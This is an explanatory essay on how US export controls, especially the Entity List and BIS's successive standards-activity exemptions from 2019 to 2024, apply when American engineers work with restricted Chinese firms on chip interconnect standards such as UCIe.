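# Export controls and chip standards work with restricted Chinese firms

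## Export controls, standards bodies and the links between dies

US export controls restrict what companies may send to or share with certain foreign firms. Technical standards are shared specifications that let products from different companies work together, and engineers from competing companies usually write them jointly. Export controls matter for standards in chip design because Chinese firms under US restrictions may belong to the same standards groups as American firms.

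Under US rules, explaining a circuit to someone who works for a Chinese company that the US government has restricted can count as an export, even if nobody ships anything or signs a contract. This can happen when a working group is drafting rules for how two dies exchange data. If an American engineer explains a circuit that synchronises the signals on dozens of parallel wires, and an employee of a restricted company is listening, the engineer's employer may need a licence.

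### When an explanation counts as an export

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply to commercial goods, software and know-how, including "dual-use" items with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, they cover everything in the United States, everything of US origin wherever it is, and some foreign-made products that contain US parts or derive from US know-how. An item that is "subject to the EAR" falls under BIS's jurisdiction but does not automatically need a licence. Whether it needs one depends on what the item is, where it is going and who will receive it.

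Information can also be an item under the EAR. A chip is a commodity, while the information needed to develop, produce or use it is "technology". DTSA's *Technology Definitions*, a page from the Pentagon's export-control office, reproduces the legal definition, which includes spoken communication as well as drawings and design files. SLAC's *Export Controlled Technology*, guidance from a US national laboratory, lists design concepts and layouts under "development", which covers every stage before serial production. A circuit drawn on a whiteboard can therefore be technology even if nobody has built it.

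Technology is "released" when, for example, a foreign person inspects a device that reveals how it works or hears an explanation of it. A release to a foreign person in the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. If the person has dialled in from Shenzhen, the release is an ordinary export. The rules also apply to transfers outside the United States, so a Japanese engineer in Tokyo who passes US-origin design data to a Chinese colleague is making a reexport.

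Many of these conversations need no licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists the items it controls by name in the Commerce Control List, and anything else subject to the EAR is labelled EAR99. Under the BIS *Deemed Exports FAQs*, sharing technology with a foreign national in the United States ordinarily requires a licence only if the technology is not EAR99 and sending it to that person's home country would require one.

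The Control List also covers less know-how than one might expect. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives the example of a product that it controls only at speeds of 400 MHz or more. A manufacturer can reach 399 MHz with techniques A, B and C, but also needs D and E to reach 400 MHz. Only D and E are "required" technology for the controlled product. Much of what engineers discuss when they design a link between chips is probably closer to A, B and C.

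The Bureau of Industry and Security places a party on the Entity List when it has reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the party is acting against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. Exporters then face extra licence requirements for any transaction involving that party. These requirements vary by firm, as the bureau's *Entity List FAQs* (2025) explain, but for some firms they cover every item subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items. An American engineer may therefore need a licence to explain a circuit to an engineer from a listed Chinese company, even when no licence is needed to explain it to one from an unlisted company.

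The Bureau of Industry and Security advises that releasing technology in the United States to someone who works for or represents a listed organisation may require a licence, even though the organisation is listed rather than the person. The bureau is more lenient with goods. An American company may sell a test board to the same person inside the United States without a licence, but exporting the board requires one. Presumably, the rules differ because someone who learns about a technology takes that knowledge home.

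Which firms the restrictions cover may also depend on who owns them. In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule that would extend the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed parties, but it has suspended the rule until 10 January 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls*, 2026).

The Department of Defense (2026) publishes a different list, under Section 1260H of a defence authorisation act, of firms it has determined to be Chinese military companies operating in the United States. Being on this list keeps a firm from US defence contracts, CBS News reported in *Pentagon adds Alibaba, others to list of Chinese companies*. It does not in itself create an export licence requirement.

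The EAR does not cover "published" technology, meaning technology in documents that anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction. An American engineer can discuss it with a listed firm as freely as with anyone else. A finished standard on a public website counts as published, but the conversations that lead up to it usually do not.

### How engineers write a standard

Standards organisations follow broadly the same sequence. A participant proposes a solution to a technical problem, such as keeping a link working when one of its wires fails. Others offer rival solutions, and the group compares them. Editors turn the preferred one into a draft, members comment and vote, and the organisation publishes the text. Companies then build products to the standard, and they or laboratories check that the products conform. At events called plugfests, competitors connect their devices to one another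 and work out why some fail to communicate.

Participants share unpublished information at most of these stages. *The EAR and "Standards-Related Activities"*, a guide from the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source software projects, describes engineers meeting in settings that are not fully public and publishing only the specification they finally agree on. Some of what they share never appears in it, and a rejected proposal may stay private permanently even if it contains as much design knowledge as the winning one. Contributors told BIS they were unsure whether such conversations could break the rules when a listed firm was present. BIS now exempts most standards work of this kind if the participants intend to publish the result.

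The type of organisation affects both who helps write a standard and who can read it. Formal standards bodies include the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), where each country has one national member, and the IEEE, an engineering association whose standards arm follows published procedures for participation, balloting and appeals. These bodies have an institutional interest in broad participation, and anyone can buy or download their standards.

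A consortium is a private organisation that companies set up for a particular technology. The founders decide what membership costs, which members can vote and how outsiders obtain the specification. In 2022, ten companies founded the consortium behind UCIe (Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express), the main international standard for connecting dies. *UCIe Consortium Incorporates, Nvidia and Alibaba Round Out Board* (Trader, 2022) reports that it had 12 board members and six working groups when it incorporated that summer. Its members included chip designers, foundries, packaging firms and cloud providers. The consortium writes the specification and also organises events to help members test their products for compliance and interoperability.

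A consortium can move faster than a formal standards body because it needs agreement only among companies that already want the technology. It can also more freely limit drafts to its members. This complicates export control, which depends heavily on whether information is public.

### Why AI chips consist of several dies

A die is a piece of silicon cut from a wafer. A package is the housing that protects the die and connects it to a circuit board. For a long time the typical processor was one die in one package. A chiplet is a die designed to share a package with others, so that together they do the work of a larger chip.

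AI accelerators, the processors that train and run large models, no longer fit on a single die. The machines that print circuits onto silicon can expose only about 26 by 33 millimetres at a time, a maximum engineers call the reticle limit. A designer who wants more arithmetic units than fit in that area has to add another die.

Defects are another reason to divide a chip. If they fall at random with density *D*, the share of dies of area *A* without defects is roughly *e*^(−*AD*). At an illustrative density of 0.1 defects per square centimetre, about 45 percent of dies measuring 8 square centimetres would have no defects, compared with 82 percent of dies measuring 2 square centimetres. The manufacturer gains only by testing the small dies before assembly and discarding the bad ones, because the chance that four untested dies all work is 0.82 to the fourth power, or about 45 percent.

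Accelerators also need memory very close to the processor. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies with its own interface standard, typically sits beside the processor in the same package. *SoC Construction Using UCIe* (Das Sharma, 2023) uses HBM to illustrate the high bandwidth and low delay that such short connections allow. The UCIe Consortium (2025) adds that companies benefit commercially because they can reuse a die in several products and make each die with the manufacturing process that suits it. The consortium has a standard to promote, but the arguments about area and defects do not depend on its endorsement.

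### The layers of a die-to-die interface

Dies in one package need a die-to-die interface, meaning the electrical connection between them and the rules for exchanging data. UCIe divides this interface into three layers, which the *UCIe Tutorial* (2023) from Hot Chips, an annual chip design conference, describes in detail. The layers are easiest to understand by following a single request for data from a processor die to another die.

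The request begins in the protocol layer, which determines what a message means. UCIe can carry PCIe and CXL, which computers already use to connect processors with accelerators, memory and other devices. It can also carry a "streaming" protocol that a vendor defines. The protocol layer passes the request down as part of a fixed-size block of data.

The next layer is the adapter, called the link layer in some other interfaces. It attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the data, to each block of data. The adapter on the receiving die repeats the calculation and requests the block again if the results differ. When the link starts up, the adapters also negotiate to select options that both dies support.

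The physical layer moves the bits. It includes the voltages and timing of the signals, the arrangement of the tiny metal bumps that join a die to the package, and the methods for testing the wires and working around faulty ones. The circuit on the whiteboard, which synchronized the signals on parallel wires, would belong in this layer.

Compatibility between dies is a matter of degree. If two dies follow UCIe's physical layer but each uses its own streaming protocol, the bits will arrive intact but the receiving die will be unable to use them. Das Sharma's list of what chiplets must have in common extends beyond the three layers to die size, power delivery, start-up procedures and security. Two companies that both claim to follow a standard may therefore still need to do further work before they can combine their products.

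In 2D packaging, the dies lie side by side on an ordinary package base, with relatively few, widely spaced connections. 2.5D packaging also places them side by side, but adds a layer or bridge beneath them, often made of silicon, with much finer wiring. 3D packaging stacks the dies and connects them vertically. UCIe has a version for each, and *UCIe 2.0 Specification* (Das Sharma, 2024) introduced the 3D one. According to 3D InCites (2025), a trade publication on chip packaging, the 2D and 2.5D versions differ only in the bump layout and the physical layer, so a company can move between them and keep its system design and software.

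A company using a shared interface still needs specialised equipment and manufacturing skill to assemble fine-pitch 2.5D and 3D packages. US controls can also apply to this assembly, because BIS, in its rules on chipmaking equipment, counts assembly, testing and packaging as part of producing an integrated circuit.

### Whether a shared interface matters

A company that designs all the processor dies in a package can connect them however it likes. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, for example, each join two large dies through Nvidia's own link. A common standard becomes valuable when dies from different companies have to work together. Chinese companies now have two candidates: UCIe, whose consortium includes some of them, and GB/T 46280, China's national chiplet interface standard. Does it matter for export control and for monitoring AI hardware whether Chinese and other firms share one interface?

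How export controls affect work with listed Chinese firms depends partly on what is shared. Anyone, including a listed firm, can read a public specification. A firm that attends the standards meetings also hears the reasoning behind the specification and the designs that were rejected. Buying another company's dies is trade in goods, and BIS can require a licence for it whatever interface the dies use.

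Monitoring where AI chips are, how much computing they do and for whom is a separate problem. US rules increasingly depend on this information. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence for advanced AI chips that they know will go to data centres providing large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The threshold is 12 million units of BIS's measure of processing performance, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. An inspector can count chips in a data centre without knowing how the dies inside them communicate. A common interface would help only if monitoring had to cover the inside of the package, for instance to check which dies are there or read the data they report about themselves.

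## Huawei's 2019 listing and the first two standards rules

On 16 May 2019, BIS added Huawei and 68 of its non-US affiliates to the Entity List. The licence requirement covered all items subject to the EAR, and BIS reviewed applications under a presumption of denial. Huawei took part in more than 400 standards organisations at the time, according to *Department of Commerce Announces Safe Harbor for Huawei Participation in Standards Development* (2020), a client alert from the Boston law firm Gesmer Updegrove. Each organisation had to decide whether Huawei's engineers could keep attending its meetings, and American companies had to decide whether their own engineers could speak when Huawei's were present.

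Within days, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) eased some of the restrictions through its *Temporary General License* (2019), which took effect on 20 May and was to last until 19 August. A general licence lets anyone who meets its conditions act without applying for permission. This one let companies maintain existing Huawei networks, support existing handsets, tell Huawei about security flaws, and work with it "as necessary for the development of 5G standards" in a "duly recognized" standards body. Before using the licence, a company had to write a certification and keep it on file.

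The licence named eight such bodies as examples, including IEEE, ISO and 3GPP, the partnership that writes the main mobile network standards. It did not name JEDEC, which writes memory chip standards, the SD Association, which writes memory card standards, or the Wi-Fi Alliance, which certifies Wi-Fi products. The work of these three was not mainly about 5G in any case. Even for 5G, companies were unsure what counted as "necessary", and BIS soon received questions about the clause's scope.

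### What four standards bodies did

The IEEE Standards Association let Huawei keep taking part in its standards work. Its *Statement on Participation of BIS Entity List Entity or Individual*, issued on 19 May, relied on the EAR's exclusion for information given out at meetings that the interested public can attend, not on the general licence, which had yet to take effect. People from a listed firm could therefore attend public sessions, propose technology, comment on drafts and vote, but they could not join leadership meetings that turned to technical matters. The association left it to participants and their lawyers to decide how to handle private conversations. A revised statement four days later kept the same access.

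IEEE also publishes journals and runs conferences, and its rules for these were stricter at first. Under its statement of 22 May, IEEE barred people from listed firms from seeing other authors' papers before acceptance, which in practice stopped them from working as ordinary peer reviewers. They also could not order IEEE merchandise, such as a coffee mug, if it would ship from the United States. On 2 June, IEEE (2019) let Huawei employees edit and review again. The South China Morning Post reported that IEEE reversed itself after a backlash from Chinese scientists and a clarification from the US government that export controls did not apply to IEEE's publishing. Huawei's access to IEEE's public standards sessions did not change during this period.

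In its answers to members' questions, IEEE also set three conditions for an "open" meeting: fees had to be reasonably related to its cost, the organisers had to intend that all interested and technically qualified people could attend, and those people had to be free to take notes. A group could have membership criteria and still qualify. Employees of listed firms still could not take part in closed technical discussions.

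IEEE also considered ownership in groups where companies held the memberships. It applied any restrictions on a listed parent to its unlisted subsidiary, because the parent could take over the subsidiary's membership and direct its vote. IEEE did not restrict an unlisted subsidiary's employees in groups where people took part as individuals.

The other three organisations' actions are known less precisely, from press reports and from their or Huawei's statements to journalists. Hou and Li (2019) reported on 29 May, in *Memory Card Industry Group Denies Suspending Huawei’s Membership*, that the SD Association denied suspending Huawei but admitted limiting the company's power within the association because of the US action. A Huawei representative gave a similar account in Android Authority's *HUAWEI was reinstated in the SD Association* (2019), saying that the association had temporarily modified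 the company's membership to comply with the order but had never cancelled it.

The Wi-Fi Alliance "temporarily restricted" Huawei's membership, according to AppleInsider. Huawei told JEDEC that it would suspend its own participation until the United States removed the ban, NDTV reported. A Huawei executive was a vice-chairman at JEDEC.

*Global standard setting bodies repose faith in Huawei* (Cheng and Ma, 2019) reports that by 30 May Huawei was back on the public member lists of JEDEC, the SD Association and the Wi-Fi Alliance, although the United States had not removed the ban. The Wi-Fi Alliance had issued no statement about the change when Android Authority noticed it. These reports show that Huawei's formal absence lasted only days, but they cannot establish that it got all its former rights back, because a member list doesn't show which meetings a member may attend or which drafts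 it receives.

### The August 2019 advisory opinion

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the 5G clause on 19 August 2019, after three months, but kept extending the rest of the general licence until 13 August 2020. BIS said that existing provisions of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) were enough to determine how the Entity List applied to standards work, including work on 5G.

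The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which coordinates the private US standards system, took this as broadly agreeing with its own view. ANSI had told BIS in June that open and unrestricted standards discussions with Huawei were not "subject to the EAR", according to its *Commerce Department Extends Waiver to US Companies for Limited Business with Huawei* (2019). If so, the discussions needed no licence, temporary or otherwise.

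That reading held only for work that was actually open. On the day it dropped the clause, BIS posted the *General Advisory Opinion Concerning Prohibited Activities in the Standards Setting or Development* context, which listed activities that required a licence if they disclosed unpublished technology subject to the EAR. They included non-public working groups and committee meetings, emails within a standards body, closed document repositories, and presentations in non-public settings. The guidance covered both formal international bodies and consortia, and it applied to any listed firm, not just Huawei.

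The opinion was unclear about groups that debate in private and publish only the result. It objected to sharing drafts and position papers "without the intent" of making the technology public, which suggests that sharing a draft of a future public standard was acceptable. Its examples of closed meetings contained no such qualification, so a company's lawyer could reasonably conclude that closed committees were prohibited even if they planned to publish their results.

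Lawyers disagreed about compliance. Gesmer Updegrove described standards organisations that decided they were compliant and American members that concluded otherwise. Huawei stayed in the meetings and kept influencing 5G standards while the more cautious American companies "self-isolated", which was nearly the opposite of what the listing was meant to achieve.

### The June 2020 rule

On 18 June 2020, BIS withdrew the opinion and wrote an exemption into the regulations. *Release of "Technology" to Certain Entities on the Entity List* (2020) covered Huawei and its 114 affiliates then listed. It let American companies share some technology with them without a licence, under three conditions. The technology had to be EAR99, or on the Commerce Control List for anti-terrorism reasons only, the list's lightest form of control. The recipients had to be members of a "standards organization". The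 companies had to be sharing the technology to help develop or revise a standard. More sensitive technology still required a licence, and the exemption did not mention software.

BIS took its definition of a standards organisation from Circular A-119, a document in which the White House's Office of Management and Budget tells federal agencies how to use privately written standards. The circular describes a "voluntary consensus standards body", which must have five attributes:

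- openness, meaning that interested parties can take part on a non-discriminatory basis and can see how the process works
- balance, meaning that a broad range of parties is involved and no single interest dominates
- due process, including notice of meetings, time to review drafts and a fair way to resolve conflicting views
- an impartial procedure for appeals
- consensus, which means general agreement but not necessarily unanimity

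Gesmer Updegrove welcomed the exemption but objected to the definition. The firm thought BIS only needed to ensure that American technology was published instead of shared with Huawei in confidence. The openness requirement has some bearing on that, but the requirement for an appeals procedure doesn't, because a group without one can publish its standard just as fully. The government had written the criteria to help agencies decide which standards to rely on, and BIS was now using them to decide who could share technology with whom.

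The objection is strongest for consortia. Unlike IEEE, a consortium run by its founders might struggle to show balance, and if it did not meet the definition, its members had no exemption, even for EAR99 technology. The same definition still applied when UCIe's consortium incorporated.

### Why companies still held back

BIS asked for comments on the rule and received 22 relevant ones: 18 from associations and industry organisations, three from companies and one from an individual. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) summarised them when it issued its next rule. All the commenters broadly supported the exemption, but most said it had not settled the uncertainty, because it covered only Huawei among the listed firms. Eight pointed out that other listed firms belonged to standards bodies or had worked in them.

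An engineer may not know who the other people in a meeting work for. One commenter explained that in organisations whose members are countries, participants declare a country but need not name their employer. Some name it anyway, but other participants often cannot see it when the meeting starts. Under the June 2020 rule, an American engineer could explain an EAR99 circuit to an unidentified listener who worked for Huawei, but not to one who worked for another listed firm.

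Checking membership lists against the Entity List helped only up to a point, because BIS could list a participant at any time, including halfway through a project. Six commenters complained of having to repeat the check. Licences were also impractical, since a single standards group may include dozens of American companies, each of which would have to apply, and drafting moves faster than BIS decides applications. Staying silent was easier than repeating the checks or applying for licences.

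Some commenters argued that excluding listed firms would create a patent problem. Standards bodies often ask members to promise that they will license any patents essential to a standard on "reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms. An excluded company makes no such promise, so if it owns an essential patent, it is free to use the patent against everyone who builds to the standard. Other commenters warned that the controls gave China a reason to write separate standards and keep American technology out of them. This was a prediction by people who wanted the controls relaxed, but BIS accepted the general point that competing national standards would not serve US interests.

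The Bureau of Industry and Security also came to accept that the damage had already begun. It wrote in *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations* (2024) that US companies had stopped sharing information in international standards bodies, partly because listed firms other than Huawei were taking part, and that standards bodies had begun to see the United States as a less than ideal place to meet.

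This evidence is testimony, much of it from interested parties. Seventeen of the 22 commenters raised concerns about reduced US participation and leadership, but most of them spoke for organisations that would benefit from lighter rules, and BIS's account draws on what such organisations told it. Neither the comments nor BIS's account gives the size of the effect. Researchers could try to measure it by comparing attendance, technical proposals and votes by company before and after May 2019, but it would be hard to separate the effect of the listing from that of the pandemic, which moved meetings online less than a year later.

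The testimony still has some value as evidence, because commenters described particular obstacles that would worry any careful legal department, and Gesmer Updegrove had reported American companies staying away before BIS asked for comments. But Huawei seems to have lost little. BIS wrote in June 2020 that the company continued to participate in many important international standards organisations, which is consistent with IEEE's decision to let it vote and with Huawei's quick return to the member lists. On this evidence, the controls probably did more to discourage some American companies than to keep Huawei out, though the complaints don't show how many companies were discouraged.

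### The September 2022 rule

On 9 September 2022, BIS replaced the exemption with a rule that changed nearly every part of it. BIS now argued that losing US leadership in standards was a greater threat to national security than letting listed firms learn about some low-level technology.

| | June 2020 | September 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may receive it | Huawei and its listed affiliates | Firms listed under section 744.11 of the EAR |
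| Technology | EAR99 or anti-terrorism controls only | The same, plus some cryptography |
| Software | Not covered | EAR99 or anti-terrorism controls only, plus some cryptography |
| Setting | An organisation that meets the A-119 definition | Any "standards-related activity" |
| Publication | No separate condition | Participants must intend to publish the standard |

BIS now looked at what participants were doing rather than whether their organisation had an appeals procedure, a change Gesmer Updegrove had wanted. A "standards-related activity" meant developing, adopting or applying a standard, including revising, interpreting and implementing one. A consortium of any structure could qualify if its members intended to publish the result. Without that intent, members needed a licence to share even EAR99 technology with a listed firm whose entry required one. The same requirement applied to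 side conversations unrelated to the standard.

BIS included software because engineers use it to support their proposals. A participant who proposes a new way to compress video, for instance, may write a program to show the others how well it works. A company wouldn't ship this demonstration code in a product. BIS included cryptography because it agreed that 5G standards had to include security from the start. It exempted the ordinary functions for encrypting and decrypting data, but not tools for breaking encryption.

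Industry had asked BIS for a broader exemption. Fourteen comments urged it to go beyond the two least restricted categories, and one suggested including hardware and chips, but BIS added only the cryptography. An American engineer working on a chip standard could therefore share general design know-how with a firm covered by the exemption, but would still need a licence for more strictly controlled technology, such as techniques D and E in BIS's example of the 400 MHz product. BIS also refused to treat everything that engineers say in standards work as "published". The EAR did not apply to the parts that were published, but engineers needed the exemption to share the rest.

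The rule left a gap that preserved some of the uncertainty BIS had set out to remove. BIS announced that the exemption applied to all entities on the Entity List. But it placed the text in section 744.11, which covers parties that act against US national security or foreign policy interests, and the exemption lifted only that section's licence requirement. BIS was increasingly adding firms to the list under other sections. Between June 2020 and July 2024, it added over 400 entities whose entries cited a provision other than 744.11.

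The September 2022 rule changed nothing for those firms. An American engineer could discuss an EAR99 circuit with Huawei in a standards meeting without a licence, but need one to repeat the explanation to a much less prominent company. The engineer now had to know whether the listener's employer was on the Entity List and, if so, which section its entry cited. Some restricted parties, such as military end users under section 744.21, might not be on the list.

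This time BIS received nine relevant comments. Six complained that the controls still discouraged US companies from taking part, and three blamed the exemption's restriction to section 744.11. One commenter expected its own legal department to keep it out of any meeting where a listed party might be present, unless BIS widened the exemption. BIS agreed that the rule was too narrow, and in July 2024 it removed qualifying standards work from the scope of the EAR.

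## The July 2024 rule on standards-related activity

Under the September 2022 rule, explaining an EAR99 circuit to Huawei in a standards meeting needed no licence but was still an export of technology subject to the EAR. On 18 July 2024, BIS (2024) moved the exemption from section 744.11, one of the sections on restricted parties, to section 734.10, which helps define what the EAR covers. Technology and software that a company releases for qualifying standards work are now "not subject to the EAR", the same status as information in a published patent.

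The move closed the gap that had kept company lawyers cautious. A qualifying release is not subject to the EAR, so the licence requirements for listed firms, military end users and embargoed countries do not apply to it. American companies can take part without worrying whether restricted parties or people from embargoed countries have joined the meeting, according to a client alert from the law firm Fenwick, *U.S. Government Removes Export Control Barriers for U.S. Companies* (2024). BIS gave the example of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets air safety standards. Russian and American regulators both take part in it, and some of its members face US restrictions unrelated to the Entity List.

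Wiley's *Commerce Department Removes Key Export Control Barriers for U.S. Industry Participants* (2024) notes that the exemption does not affect military technical data, which the State Department controls under separate regulations. Section 734.10 exempts only technology and software, so the EAR still directly restricts some activities of Americans, such as helping with missiles or with certain military-intelligence uses.

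The exemption also applies to a particular release, not to the information itself. Showing a listed firm an unpublished circuit in a working group can be exempt, but emailing the firm the same circuit a week later to help with one of its own products is subject to the EAR. Published information, by contrast, stays outside the EAR regardless of its use.

### The three conditions

A release has to meet three conditions. It must be for a standards-related activity, the technology or software must belong to an eligible class, and the standard must be published or the participants must intend to publish it.

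BIS defines the activity broadly. Its *Patents and standards-related activity*, which reproduces section 734.10, defines a standard as any document that gives rules, guidelines or product characteristics "for common and repeated use". In July 2024, BIS dropped a phrase that had limited the definition to voluntary standards, because governments sometimes make these compulsory. It also made clear that work on a standard counts as standards-related activity both before and after publication. That matters for chips, since most conformity testing happens once a standard exists and companies have built products to it. The tester does not have to belong to the organisation that wrote the standard.

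It is less clear whether the rule covers plugfests, where vendors test their products together. One commenter told BIS that information technology standards often lack the detail to guarantee that two products will work together. Vendors therefore hold plugfests in confidence, often before announcing their products. BIS replied that it agreed with most of the comments on the definition, but did not mention plugfests. The Linux Foundation takes this reply as an apparent endorsement of them. The rule's wording supports that reading, because "implementing" a standard and "conformity assessment procedures" both count as standards-related activity.

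Two commenters wanted the definition to cover members' discussions of emerging issues, and one of them also mentioned industry trends, but BIS added no such wording. A talk about the future of chiplet packaging may therefore fall outside the exemption, even at a consortium's own meeting, unless it relates to a particular standard.

The July 2024 rule did not change the eligible class, which still consisted of EAR99 items, items that BIS controls for anti-terrorism reasons only, and some cryptography. In October 2024, BIS's *Export Administration Regulations* (2024), a rule on space exports, added to it some spacecraft software and technology, including material on servicing and assembling spacecraft in orbit. BIS argued that these standards were crucial to flight safety and would be left to foreign actors if Americans did not take part. It kept its controls on more sensitive technology for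 remote sensing and radiation-hardened chips.

The spacecraft addition shows that BIS will include more tightly controlled technology when it thinks standards work in a particular field needs it. BIS has made no similar addition for advanced chips.

Under the third condition, the group must intend to publish the standard, but not necessarily the information that engineers exchange while writing it. A rejected proposal can therefore stay private for good and still qualify. Presumably a project that collapses before publication qualifies too, since intent is enough. The Linux Foundation expects participants to show that intent with clear documentation, such as meeting minutes.

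The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the July 2024 rule as an interim final rule, which took effect at once while BIS invited comments until 16 September. As of 7 April 2026, BIS's amendment history for section 734.10 listed only the July and October 2024 rules, so the exemption apparently remained interim. It is still fully binding, but BIS could narrow it as quickly as it created it, because export rules are exempt from the usual requirements for advance notice and public comment.

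### A meeting with a listed firm

Suppose a working group is revising a die-to-die interface and intends to publish the result. An American chip company sends an engineer, and so does a Chinese firm whose Entity List entry covers every item subject to the EAR.

The American engineer first proposes a register layout. Registers are small storage locations in a die that software reads to check the link or writes to configure it. The layout defines what each bit means, such as which one indicates a failed wire. If the company has correctly classified the layout as EAR99, this release is exempt. It remains exempt even if the group chooses a rival's layout and nobody outside the group sees the rejected one.

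Suppose someone doubts that the link can run at the proposed speed, and the engineer responds by showing design data from the company's unreleased AI accelerator. This release is not exempt, even though its purpose is to improve a standard. BIS controls advanced accelerators, and the technology required to develop them, for reasons beyond anti-terrorism, which makes the data ineligible. The company would need a licence, and would probably need one to show the data to an unlisted Chinese firm too.

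The line between controlled and uncontrolled data is less certain. The same slide might show a measured error rate, the spacing of the bumps and part of the circuitry that gives the accelerator its performance. Technology is controlled along with the controlled features only if it is "required" for them, as techniques D and E are in the 400 MHz example, so the circuitry may be controlled even if the error rate is exempt. The company can ask BIS for a classification, but the answer may not arrive until after the meeting.

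The company could also remove the control by publishing the data, but chip companies are unlikely to publish the design of an unreleased product.

Next, the engineer offers the listed firm a test die so that its laboratory in Shenzhen can check the proposal. The die is not exempt because it is a commodity, and section 734.10 covers only technology and software. Shipping it requires a licence even if it is EAR99 and the laboratory will use it only to test conformity with a published standard. A simulation model of the same circuit is software, so the engineer could share it if it belonged to the eligible class.

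Information learned by inspecting the die may be treated differently from the die itself. If the listed firm's engineer measures the die's signals at a plugfest and then hands the die back, the measurements could be exempt as conformity testing, provided they reveal nothing outside the eligible class. The engineer would still need a licence to take the die back to Shenzhen.

After the session, the two engineers talk privately about a product that would combine a die from each company in one package. The American explains unpublished details of their own company's die so that the listed firm can design a matching one. This release is not exempt, even though the engineers met at a standards event, because it is for a joint product.

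The same details might have been exempt if the engineers had been working out why their two implementations of the standard failed to connect, even in a private conversation, since vendors at plugfests also talk one to one and in confidence. Many real conversations would mix that purpose with product development, because companies implement a standard by building products, and BIS gives no test for separating the two. Wiley calls the exemption a "bright-line exception", which fairly describes who may receive the information, but the limits on what they may discuss are much less clear.

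In 2025, Cadence Design Systems, a chip design software company, pleaded guilty to exporting design software, hardware and semiconductor design items without a licence. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that its combined penalties and forfeitures came to $140 million. BIS alleged that Cadence had reason to know that its customer was an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology, which is on the Entity List. The case was about sales rather than standards, but it involved the kinds of material that chip engineers exchange.

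### When a consortium's standard is "published"

Under section 734.7 of the EAR, a document is "published" only if the public can obtain it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". One consortium told BIS that it gave its standards only to members, although anyone who accepted its terms and paid its dues could join. It had concluded that its standards were not published and that its work did not qualify for the exemption.

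BIS disagreed, replying that an organisation can charge for its standards, or reserve them for members, and still count as publishing them, as long as "any member of the interested public" can join by paying the dues. Section 734.7 already treats a document as published if anyone who wants it can subscribe, and BIS applied much the same reasoning to membership.

That answer dealt with fees but not with secrecy. Another commenter had pointed out that virtually all standards carry copyright notices and that many organisations forbid copying or distributing them. BIS said that the new exemption made it unnecessary to change the definition of "published". This is circular, because the exemption applies only to standards that meet that definition. BIS almost certainly did not mean to exclude every copyrighted standard, since that would leave almost nothing to exempt. But a consortium that makes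 members keep the final specification confidential has less reason to assume the exemption covers it, because a duty not to pass on a document looks very much like a restriction on its dissemination.

BIS's membership condition could also be a problem for a consortium that excludes listed firms. If only members can obtain the specification and listed firms may not join, some interested companies cannot get it at any price, so it is hard to call the standard published. The members would then lose the exemption for the whole project, because the third condition depends on the standard rather than on who receives a particular piece of information.

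In the rule, BIS did not discuss consortia that exclude listed firms and let only members read a standard. Such a consortium might argue that the "interested public" means people with whom its members can lawfully do business. That argument seems weak, because BIS wrote "any member" and created the exemption so that Americans could work alongside listed firms. Excluding those firms probably puts the exemption for such a standard at risk.

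Losing the exemption might do little practical harm to a consortium that has excluded all listed firms, because most of the people with whom sharing EAR99 technology requires a licence would be gone. The remaining members would need the exemption mainly when they discussed cryptography, when a participant faced some other restriction, or when BIS listed a member partway through the project. A consortium that barred only some listed firms would be worse off, because its members would still need the exemption to talk to the rest.

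A consortium can avoid most of this by putting the finished specification on a public website. Section 734.7 counts that as publication, so the third condition no longer depends on who may join, and members would keep the exemption even if the consortium excluded listed firms. But if visitors must promise not to share the document, or if the consortium refuses copies to listed firms, the posting may not count as publication and the same doubts apply. For UCIe or any similar consortium, the terms of outside access to the specification may therefore matter more than the terms of membership.

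### Why BIS accepted the risk

BIS concluded that the threat to national security from ceding American leadership in standards "far outweighs" the risk of releasing low-level technology to listed firms. It reasoned that standards work will continue whether or not American companies take part. If they stay away, foreign companies will choose the benchmarks, and American companies will have to change their products to match or lose market share. BIS added that adversarial countries were already coordinating and subsidising work in international standards bodies to benefit their own firms. It expected the releases to do little harm because more sensitive technology would remain controlled.

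One commenter also said that many listed firms are large and find vulnerabilities in hardware and software that other companies use. If standards groups excluded these firms, the commenter argued, the firms might write competing standards and keep the vulnerabilities they found to themselves.

The best argument against the rule is that, within standards work, it removes most of the control that the Entity List adds. Sending sensitive chip technology to China already requires a licence, whether or not the recipient is listed. For technology, listing a Chinese firm mainly adds control over EAR99 and other lightly controlled material. BIS imposed that control on particular firms because it had specific reasons to think they threatened US interests. It is hard to see why Huawei's entry covers EAR99 know-how unless that know-how could do harm in Huawei's hands, and a standards meeting is a good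 place to acquire it.

"Low-level" also describes each item separately, not everything a participant learns over time. An engineer who attends a working group for two years can learn which designs failed and why, and which problems competitors expect in the next generation. Even if none of this is sensitive enough to appear on the Commerce Control List, together it could save a company a good deal of trial and error.

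The exemption may also be easy to apply too broadly. The definition of a standard sets no minimum number of companies and does not require a standards organisation, so two firms could describe a joint project as a standard if they intended to publish a specification. Companies generally classify their own technology and have no duty under the EAR to report exempt releases. BIS also receives no licence applications for these releases that would show what listed firms are receiving.

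BIS did not estimate how much know-how listed firms would gain, so its conclusion that the benefit outweighs the risk is a judgement.

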